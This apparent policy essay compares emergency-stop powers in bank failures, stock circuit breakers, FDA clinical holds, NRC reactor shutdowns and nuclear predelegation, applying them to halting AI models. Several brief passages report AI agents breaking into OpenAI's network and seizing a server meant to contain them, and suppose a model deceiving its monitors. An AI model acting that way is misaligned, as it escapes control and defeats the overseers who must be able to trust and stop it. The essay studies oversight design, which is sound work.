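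The Fed's reviewers called its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank "too deliberative" and blamed a culture of seeking consensus and continually gathering evidence. The San Francisco supervisors had the authority to issue ratings themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from Washington staff, who also graded their performance. Employees told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

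Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review. The reviewers partly blamed policies from before his tenure but admitted that the effect of those policies was hard to judge. But other investigators reached similar conclusions about the delay. The Fed's inspector general found that supervision had not evolved as the bank grew (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), and GAO concluded that regulators had not escalated in time. A prompt memorandum might still not have saved the bank, because its board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

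In April 2022 the bank was in breach of its limit on interest-rate risk, and its managers responded by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would stay. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and it later switched to less conservative assumptions there too. Management did not give the directors a proper account of the liquidity problem until November 2022.

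### From Wednesday to Monday

The run began after the bank tried to repair its finances. The table combines a timeline from the House Financial Services Committee (2023) with officials' testimony and later accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank announces that it has sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wants to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
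| Thursday morning | The bank tells supervisors that deposits are stable |
| Thursday afternoon | Barr first hears that the bank is under stress |
| Thursday evening | The bank tells the FDIC about the run; customers have withdrawn $42 billion that day |
| Friday morning | With about $100 billion more due to leave that day, California declares the bank insolvent and puts the FDIC in charge |
| Saturday and Sunday | The FDIC looks for a buyer |
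| Sunday | New York closes a second bank, Signature; officials announce the guarantee and the lending programme |
| Monday morning | Customers of both banks can reach all their money, and the lending programme is open |

Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits about 35 times as fast on its last full day. Thursday's withdrawals and those expected on Friday came to roughly 85% of its deposits. Regulators normally close banks after business hours, but they could not wait until the evening. The times of Barr's first warning and the bank's reassurance that morning come from his testimony, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023).

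FDIC chair Martin Gruenberg testified that officials worked "through the night" on Thursday, according to S&P Global. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDIC received only one valid bid for the bank that weekend, and that accepting it would have cost more than liquidating the bank. The FDIC then extended the sale, and 18 parties made offers.

### The powers behind the weekend

When an American bank fails, the authority that licensed it closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes control immediately, without going through the ordinary bankruptcy courts. It can sell the bank, pay out the insured deposits, or move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary institution that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. The shareholders lose their investment, but customers can keep using their accounts.

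Since 1991 the FDIC has generally had to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, which usually leaves uninsured depositors with losses. Congress allowed one exception, for cases where the cheapest option would endanger the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (updated July 2026) explains how this systemic risk exception works. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury secretary must then consult the president and determine both that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. On a single Sunday in 2023, both boards voted unanimously and the secretary agreed.

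The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets it lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances" with the Treasury secretary's approval. Healthy banks also held bonds that had lost value, and a run would have forced them to sell at a loss. The programme let them instead borrow for up to a year against government securities at face value. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover any losses to the Fed.

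The emergency decision needed agreement from a larger number of senior officials than the memorandum did, yet it took about two days, while the memorandum was still unfinished after seven months. So the number of people who must agree does not by itself explain slow decisions. That weekend, everyone accepted that a bank had failed, the law specified which question officials had to answer, and they had to answer it before markets opened on Monday. The people drafting the memorandum had no such deadline and could always ask for another examination.

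### What officials had settled beforehand

Congress had already settled who votes, what majority they need, what they must find and what the FDIC may then do. It had also required the FDIC to recover any loss through a special charge on banks, and in this case the FDIC levied the charge on 110 banks that had large uninsured deposits. After a decision, the Treasury secretary has three days to notify Congress, GAO must review each use of the exception, and the Fed must report regularly on its emergency loans. Congress has since required the failed bank's regulator to account for its supervision as well.

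The trigger is much vaguer, because no numerical threshold defines when harm to financial stability becomes serious, so the boards had to gather evidence during the crisis. FDIC and Fed staff contacted banks over the weekend to ask how fast deposits were leaving, and Treasury staff met investors and a venture capital association. The Treasury took balance sheet data from reports dated 31 December, which were ten weeks old.

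The officials also had to set the terms of the loans. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the programme could open on Monday because it ran on the systems of the discount window, the Fed's permanent lending facility. But the interest rate on the loans followed market expectations, and by late 2023 it had fallen below the rate the Fed paid banks on their reserves, so a bank could profit by borrowing from the Fed and leaving the money there. New loans peaked at $78 billion in a single week of January 2024, ten months after the panic, and the Fed closed the gap between the two rates that month.

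This was a modest drawback of moving so quickly. Borrowers repaid every loan, and the Fed lost nothing, according to the Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025). The improvised part was also temporary, because the programme stopped making loans after a year.

It is harder to establish whether the intervention prevented a wider crisis. Deposit losses at smaller banks slowed within a week and stopped the week after, but GAO could not separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the lending programme, or tell what would have happened without either. Arseneau and colleagues, who work at the Fed, credit both measures with helping to avert a systemic crisis. A third bank, First Republic, had suffered heavy withdrawals since 10 March and still failed on 1 May.

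### Whether rescues encourage risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. A depositor who expects a rescue has less reason to check whether a bank is sound, and a bank whose depositors do not check can take risks more cheaply. GAO found general agreement among the academics and in the studies it consulted that invoking the exception creates moral hazard. Kandrac and Schlusche (2025), in *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard*, warn that emergency lending can also make later crises more likely and more severe.

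The guarantee cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.7 billion, which uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost. Few people had thought either bank was too big to fail before the rescue, so large depositors elsewhere may now expect the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials with broad discretion may have "itchy trigger fingers" and intervene before anyone has shown the need. But the shareholders lost everything and regulators removed the senior managers at once, so nobody running a bank would want the same outcome. The objection that one rescue leads people to expect another is strongest for depositors, who lost nothing.

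A power to halt an AI model would create much less moral hazard than a guarantee of bank deposits, because a halt costs the developer money and protects nobody from the consequences of their own bad choices. A government promise to pay for damage done by a model would be closer to a deposit guarantee. Some moral hazard would remain even without such a promise, because a developer that expects officials to catch dangerous models may spend less on its own checks.

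### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have a faster arrangement, which pauses trading automatically when prices fall far enough. The New York Stock Exchange proposed these pauses, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, the first version, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* lists the current thresholds as percentage falls in the S&P 500 index from its previous close.

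| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The systems that distribute market prices trigger the halt. Each of the two lower thresholds can stop trading only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), so once trading resumes after a 7% halt, it continues unless the fall reaches 13%. Each share reopens through an auction. On Nasdaq, if the auction price would be too far from the last sale price, the halt lasts another five minutes and the permitted range widens.

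Traders accept these halts for two reasons. A mistaken 15-minute halt does little damage, so the exchanges can use a trigger that does not depend on why prices fell. The halt also covers every American stock exchange and the options markets at the same moment, so no exchange loses business to a rival that keeps trading, whereas an AI company that pauses alone could.

### What AI regulators lack

Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors is fair, but Silicon Valley Bank shows that such people can find problems and still not prevent a failure. The Fed had 15 full-time supervisors on the bank at the end of 2022, and they had legal powers and found most of what was wrong. METR's team at Anthropic has six people and can only advise. Better access would shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but the Fed lost most of its 16 months after it had noticed.

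AI regulators also lack standard figures. Banks report assets, capital and deposits every quarter in a common format, but AI companies have no agreed measure of danger to report. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating, so a circuit breaker based on such a number would trip at random or not at all.

Standard measures can also mislead. One common measure of stable funding made Silicon Valley Bank look safe because it treated a few large, nervous depositors the same as many small ones. The bank also did not have to subtract unrealised losses on certain securities from its reported capital, and supervisors gave its capital their highest rating seven months before it failed. An AI threshold would come under the same pressure as the bank's internal limits, especially if the company bound by it also designs the test.

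A failing bank is easy to recognise once it cannot pay its customers. The boards in 2023 could argue about how far a panic would spread, but they knew that $42 billion had left Silicon Valley Bank. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw agents getting into the company's network and still judged that the test could go on. A regulator looking at the same evidence might well have hesitated too.

Practice in using emergency powers also matters. Officials had invoked the systemic risk exception five times during the 2008–2009 crisis, and the FDIC had long experience of closing banks. A receiver can also keep a service running under new management. No American authority has a comparable power over an AI company, so the government could deal with a suspected fault in Anthropic's models only by cutting off users.

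Some of the banking arrangements don't depend on good measurements or long practice, so Congress could adopt them for AI while researchers still disagree about how to measure danger. A statute could specify who must vote to halt a model and what they must find, limit how long the halt lasts without a second vote, and require a public report afterwards. The Commerce Department had not publicly settled any of these matters when it acted against Anthropic.

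Automatic halts could also work for AI where a machine can reliably detect the event that triggers them. OpenAI's rule that work stops if a model in training reaches the internet is close to a circuit breaker. It doesn't require a measure of overall danger, and a short halt after a false alarm would do the company little harm. But the rule binds only OpenAI, which can change it, and there is no public procedure for resuming work like the one exchanges use to resume trading.

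## How drug and nuclear regulators stop an activity at short notice

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because prices are easy to measure, but drug and nuclear regulators often have to act before they know how dangerous something is. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the testing and sale of drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Both have stopped a large activity at short notice on incomplete evidence, then taken longer to decide when it could resume.

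### The vaccine pause of April 2021

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended pausing its use. Anne Schuchat was deputy head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and Peter Marks ran the FDA division responsible for vaccines. Their agencies were reviewing six cases of a rare blood clot in the brain with a low platelet count, among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

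The agencies had reason to stop the vaccine during a pandemic, even at less than one case per million doses, because doctors needed to learn about the condition quickly. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, a blood thinner that might be dangerous for these patients. Schuchat and Marks also asked doctors to report further cases to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national database that accepts reports from anyone. The agencies therefore did not have to rely on the manufacturer to learn about problems, whereas governments mostly rely on AI companies to learn about problems with AI.

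The pause had no legal force. The FDA left the vaccine's authorisation in place, so doctors could still lawfully give it. Even so, federal vaccination sites, states and large pharmacy chains stopped using the vaccine within about a day.

The CDC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met on 14 April and postponed their vote, and POZ, a health magazine, reported that they would meet again on 23 April. Several members thought six cases were too few to show who was at risk. Many people had also been vaccinated within the previous two weeks and might still fall ill. Other members objected that postponing the vote was itself a decision, because it prolonged the pause. They were right that waiting now kept vaccinations on hold. Two days earlier, before the pause, vaccinations would have continued while the committee waited.

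By 23 April the CDC had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting disorder among about 8 million doses, all in women, three of whom had died. The known rate had doubled, and for women under 50 it was about seven per million. The committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine for all adults again. CDC modelling suggested that resuming would prevent hundreds of deaths and cause a few dozen cases. The agencies lifted the pause that evening and added a warning to the vaccine's information sheets.

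The committee had much better evidence after the ten days, but the wait harmed the vaccine's reputation. In an April survey by KFF, a health research organisation, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with about seven in ten for each of its two rivals. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about vaccination in some way. Yet the share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly from March.

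The pause's effect on uptake is harder to establish. Daily vaccinations nationwide peaked that week and then fell, but by then most of the people eager for a vaccine had already had one. The evidence of lasting damage is much stronger for this one vaccine than for vaccination as a whole. Regulators' worry about the clots proved justified. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

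### Drug trials that start unless the FDA objects

The FDA has stronger powers over drugs that are still in testing. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the agency its plan and its evidence so far. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives them unless the agency objects. This keeps slow reviews from delaying research, but volunteers could be exposed to a danger that the reviewer missed.

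The FDA can delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one under way by imposing a clinical hold. It can do this if the risk to volunteers appears unreasonable and significant, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, so it does not have to prove that the drug is harmful. An official can give the order by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. During a hold, the company may not recruit new participants and must take existing ones off the drug unless the FDA agrees that continuing is safer for them.

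Once the FDA puts a trial on hold, the trial cannot resume without the agency's permission. The FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days after the company has answered every objection, but the trial must wait even if the agency misses that deadline. AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British participant fell ill. The British trial resumed six days later, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

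During a trial, companies must also tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. They have seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. These deadlines are about as long as those for AI incidents in California and Europe, but one such reaction in one volunteer is enough to require a report.

Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA may issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product if it could reasonably be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Johnson & Johnson applied for one for its Covid-19 vaccine on 4 February 2021 and received it 23 days later, whereas an ordinary review takes six to ten months. The FDA can also revoke an authorisation, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine,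 a malaria drug, for some Covid-19 patients. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on 15 June, after trials had found no benefit.

### The order that shut Peach Bottom

In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a week to order a shutdown at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania then run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that on 24 March its regional office received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Inspectors began watching the control room almost continuously the next day. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) set out a rota that covered all 24 hours. An investigator interviewed the staff over the weekend. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours; the other was already off for refuelling.

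The NRC took seven days from the tip to the order. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom* (1987), Victor Stello, the NRC's most senior staff official, credited the weekend interviews for the speed. He had signed the order and made it immediately effective. A licence holder can usually ask for a hearing before an order takes effect, but the NRC can require immediate compliance when public safety demands it.

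The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes Stello as writing that the NRC "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. Under that standard, doubt is enough to stop a reactor, so Stello did not have to show that an accident was close. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, went on collecting evidence while the bank carried on as before.

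The delay was far longer, however, if counted from the first sign of the problem. According to the order, staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or been inattentive for at least five months. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) concluded that the problem had been widespread and that managers had neither corrected it nor reported it to the NRC. An inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, 21 months before the tip, though the operator said he had only been pretending. Nobody established whether such behavior continued throughout those 21 months, so five months is the better-supported figure.

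Peach Bottom already had more supervision than most plants. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at power stations, with on-site offices and immediate access to the plant. In February 1988 Thomas Murley, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told Maryland's members of Congress that Peach Bottom had three, while most stations with two reactors had two. The NRC released this testimony with Gutierrez (1987) in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. The resident inspectors still did not uncover the sleeping, which happened mostly at night. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the shutdown led the NRC to allow inspections without advance notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), plant staff may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

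The allegation in Gutierrez's memo came from Peach Bottom's operators, one of whom reportedly said he had to wake an NRC inspector twice during the round-the-clock watch. The NRC's internal investigators did not substantiate the claim. They found that the inspector had become very tired and had left the control room to revive himself, as his instructions required. Watching an uneventful process at five in the morning is hard for everyone, including inspectors.

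Restarting the plant took two years. Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan in August 1987, but the NRC delayed its review because the plan did not address the managers' failure to find their own problems. The commissioners approved a restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The second reactor stayed shut down until December.

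The NRC had not decided beforehand what a plant must do to reopen. According to GAO, the NRC adopted restart guidelines in March 1990, a year after its decision on restarting Peach Bottom. In 1987 GAO had also found that the NRC had no guidelines on how severe a plant's problems must be before it closes the plant. The Commerce Department had a similar gap when it took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. But Peach Bottom operated under an NRC licence, so the NRC could demand a plan, inspect the results and hold public meetings before it let the reactors run.

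### Limits that shut a reactor without an order

Most reactor shutdowns for safety reasons need no order from the NRC. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), each plant's licence contains technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company may run the plant. Some limit physical quantities such as temperature and pressure, and automatic systems act before the reactor reaches those limits. If the reactor exceeds one anyway, the company must shut it down and needs the NRC's permission to restart it.

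Other limits concern the condition of the safety equipment. For example, a typical plant has diesel generators that power its cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails. If one generator breaks, the company may have 72 hours to repair it. If it misses that deadline, it must take the reactor out of operation within six hours and cool it down within 36. For combinations of failures that the specifications do not address, staff usually have one hour to start preparing a shutdown. These deadlines apply once a layer of protection is lost, even if nobody has proved that the reactor has become dangerous.

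Fixed limits can also be wrong for the situation. NRC regulations once forbade any departure from a licence, even in an emergency, as the NRC explained when it proposed to change them. The rule it adopted is 10 CFR 50.54(x), which a newer set of reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations repeats almost word for word. A company may take reasonable action that breaks a limit if three conditions hold:

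- there is an emergency;
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no permitted action that would protect the public as well is immediately apparent.

Under the next paragraph, 50.54(y), the lowest-ranking person who can approve the action is a licensed senior operator, who holds an advanced licence and is normally in or near the control room. More senior company staff may also approve it, and NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that they need neither such a licence nor the agreement of someone who has one. Giving staff this authority in advance is called predelegation, and armed forces also use it, sometimes for far more dangerous acts.

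Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must then tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within one hour at most. The company does not need the NRC's permission, so the operator loses no time waiting for an answer. The NRC still learns of the departure early enough to send help or question the decision during the emergency.

### Comparing the default rules

A missed decision has very different effects in these cases.

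| Activity | If nobody decides in time | What allows it after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| New drug trial | It starts after 30 days | Notice from the FDA that the hold is over |
| Vaccine in public use | It continues | In 2021, a new recommendation from the CDC and FDA |
| Reactor with broken safety equipment | It shuts down when the repair time runs out | Repair |
| Reactor that has exceeded a safety limit | It shuts down | Permission from the NRC |
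| Reactor under a shutdown order | It stays shut | Permission from the NRC |

A drug trial can safely start if the FDA simply doesn't object, partly because an ethics committee must also approve it. Early trials also usually involve only a few dozen volunteers, so a mistake harms few people. A reactor accident could affect a whole region, which justifies requiring the regulator's explicit approval before a reactor starts. In both fields, a stopped activity usually stays stopped until someone can show that the problem is gone.

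Training an AI model is more like running a drug trial than operating a reactor, because at the leading companies it continues until somebody objects. But no regulator has to read a plan before the work starts, and the work can involve tens of thousands of agents from the outset, as OpenAI's did when it resumed testing in July 2026. Executive Order 14409 also allows 30 days, but it doesn't include a power to impose a hold.

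A binding 30-day wait before internal deployment would slow research at first and then become harder to keep in force. If research moved at ten times its old pace, each wait would delay what used to be ten months of progress, and companies would press for exemptions. They would accept a shorter wait more easily, but if they could still deploy a model whenever the agency didn't object in time, an understaffed agency would let some models through without reviewing them.

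### What an AI equivalent would need

As with circuit breakers, regulators cannot yet set nuclear-style limits based on a capability score, because there is no agreed measure of AI danger. The lack of a measure matters much less for limits on safety equipment. A reactor must shut down when a generator has been broken for too long, and an AI rule could similarly require a company to pause a run if its monitoring fails or if agents gain control of a server meant to contain them. Engineers can check for both conditions without such a measure.

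Under a rule modelled on reactor safety limits, OpenAI would have needed outside permission to restart its tests in July 2026, after agents had taken over a server. An official might have accepted the repair, as OpenAI did, but would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the server.

Such limits cover only failures that somebody has foreseen. Peach Bottom's instruments could not detect that the operators were asleep, and an AI model might deceive its monitors while all the monitoring equipment appears to work.

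Reactor regulation also relies on named people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators and senior operators must each hold a personal licence, and a company may not let anyone else handle the controls. After Peach Bottom, the NRC proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. In one letter, *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988), the NRC told a former shift superintendent that licence holders are "individually accountable to the NRC" as well as to their managers.

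An AI company could likewise have a licensed person on duty for each large run, with the power to stop it and a legal duty to report certain events. Someone who could lose a licence for ignoring a warning has a good reason to refuse a manager who wants to carry on to meet a release date. OpenAI's on-call staff now have the power to pause an experiment, but they have no duty to anyone outside the company. Regulators would first have to decide what the licence exam covers, and there is no settled body of knowledge to test. A licence alone is also not much of a safeguard, since the supervisors who slept on duty at Peach Bottom all worked under a licensing system.

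Resident inspectors are the easiest part to copy, because the evaluators whom Anthropic has invited inside already have similar access. The main difference is that an NRC inspector reports to an agency that can close the plant that week, while METR can only advise. AI inspectors would also need access to automated records, since nobody can watch thousands of agents in person. Peach Bottom suggests that employees also need a way to reach the regulator directly, because three inspectors on the site missed what a tip revealed.

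### The cost of stopping too readily

Regulators may stop activities too often because people notice the harm from what regulators allow more easily than the harm from delay. Doctors can identify a patient who develops a blood clot after vaccination, but nobody can identify the people who died of Covid-19 because a clinic had no vaccine for ten days. Halting an AI model unnecessarily could also cause harm that is hard to see, for example if hospitals or security teams depend on the model.

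Shutting something down can also be dangerous. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases in which obeying a limit would force a plant to shut down without making anyone safer. The plant can then ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for a while. AI companies would need something similar. OpenAI uses AI systems to monitor its agents, so an order to switch off every copy of a model might also switch off the monitor. An engineer with authority like the senior operator's could keep the monitor running and report the decision within the hour.

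People will also avoid triggering a stop if it is very expensive. Philadelphia Electric lost two years of operation, and its chairman, Joseph Paquette, still disputed parts of the NRC's case when he paid the fine (Paquette (1988), in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Units 2 and 3*). An AI company that expected a similar loss would have a strong motive to define incidents narrowly. Short stops with known conditions for restarting reduce that motive, as the vaccine pause did by setting a date for the next meeting. They also reduce the losses from a mistaken stop, which matters more in AI than in nuclear power because officials would be mistaken more often.

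## Delegated authority in nuclear command and in armies

A senior reactor operator may break a licence limit in an emergency without asking anyone first. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few generals and admirals similar discretion over nuclear weapons. A Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could order a response, and an enemy who expected that would have a reason to strike Washington first.

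Relying on the president's legal successors would not have solved the problem. One attack could kill most of them, and few would know enough about the war plans to take over (Feaver and Geers, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*). Predelegation avoided this because the president decided beforehand what he would want done, and a commander who could not reach him would carry out that decision. The president could take control again once communications returned.

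### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower first let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft from that February, which limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

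Officials then took about two years to turn the authorisation into instructions, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) dates the revisions from January 1959 to May 1960. A commander could act only if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The instructions also covered only major attacks, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or an assault meant to destroy major American forces abroad.

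The version for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

Eisenhower also restricted who held this power. He told a meeting in 1958 that six or seven top commanders would read the instructions and have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained many of these documents, reports that he did not want the commanders to pass the authority down to lower commanders without his specific approval. He had a senior defence official brief them in person so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

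The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described the then-current version to President Lyndon Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). That version covered four situations.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president first | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
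| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that would not endanger the command itself | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union |

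Commanders had more freedom where a mistake would do less harm. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces.

According to Feaver and Geers, the main weakness of the arrangement was that it relied on the commanders' integrity. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Nothing in the declassified instructions allows a commander to strike first in that way.

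### The flaw that Johnson corrected in 1968

On 14 October 1968 the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, told Johnson what the orders required if the president were dead or missing. According to the White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), an attack on the United States would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was an accident. Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union.

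Clifford recommended allowing a limited response against one country, answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and splitting the instructions into two documents. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that Clifford first proposed the changes in a memorandum of 25 September. Johnson took 20 days to decide, but he had approved the earlier orders four and a half years before, in March 1964. The Soviet Union and China had openly fallen out by then, so an order to attack both was out of date when he approved it. Burr found no explanation for why nobody changed it sooner. Secrecy probably contributed, because few people could read the orders and object. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied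 that any such authority existed.

A decision made in advance saves time in an emergency, but it can be wrong by the time someone uses it. Feaver and Geers report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of these authorisations. It is not publicly known whether any survive.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver (2017) explained to a Senate committee, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, why no arrangement of this kind is fully satisfactory. Nuclear weapons must be usable when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. Predelegation, for example, makes a response more certain but increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

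Locks called permissive action links reduced the danger of unauthorized use. They keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, so soldiers can guard a weapon without being able to use it. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President John F. Kennedy committed the government to buying them for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one, according to the National Security Archive.

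A commander with predelegated authority also needs the codes that unlock the weapons, because the authority is meant for a time when nobody in Washington can send them. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. The locks therefore stopped thieves and junior officers but not the few people who held the president's advance permission.

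Strict controls can also fail because tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which their senior commanders may not know about. Feaver calls this the paradox of control. For example, a former launch officer claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force denies this.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

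Soviet leaders also feared losing contact with their forces but rejected predelegation, which Blair (2014) calls anathema in a political culture of centralised control. They built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, that could send the launch order if they were dead.

The best-documented part is a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair reconstructed the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The first missile carried a radio transmitter and relayed a launch order to the second, which took off from its silo without help from a local crew. The system could do this only after the general staff activated it.

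It is less certain whether a person had to approve the final order. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains contradictory testimony. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch and nobody would need to press a button. He added that the system stayed off except in a crisis. In 1993 Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped to design the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union never built it. Surikov said the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

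One general said the Soviet military had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, but several other witnesses said such a trigger was in place for use in crises (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, gave an account that could explain some of the confusion. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials would first switch the system on. It would then monitor for nuclear explosions and, if it detected any, try to contact the leadership. If nobody answered, retaliation was to follow, but the process was not fully automatic. West Hawaii Today (2012) adds that a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The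 Soviet Union most likely deployed a system with people at the last step and at least considered one without them.

Perimeter's one advantage was that a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was genuine, because retaliation would follow even if he died. But RAND lists a false signal from Perimeter among three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Once the system was switched on, silence from the leadership helped to trigger a launch, whereas a commander under predelegation who heard nothing from the president still had to judge whether an attack had happened.

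### What a few minutes of doubt were worth

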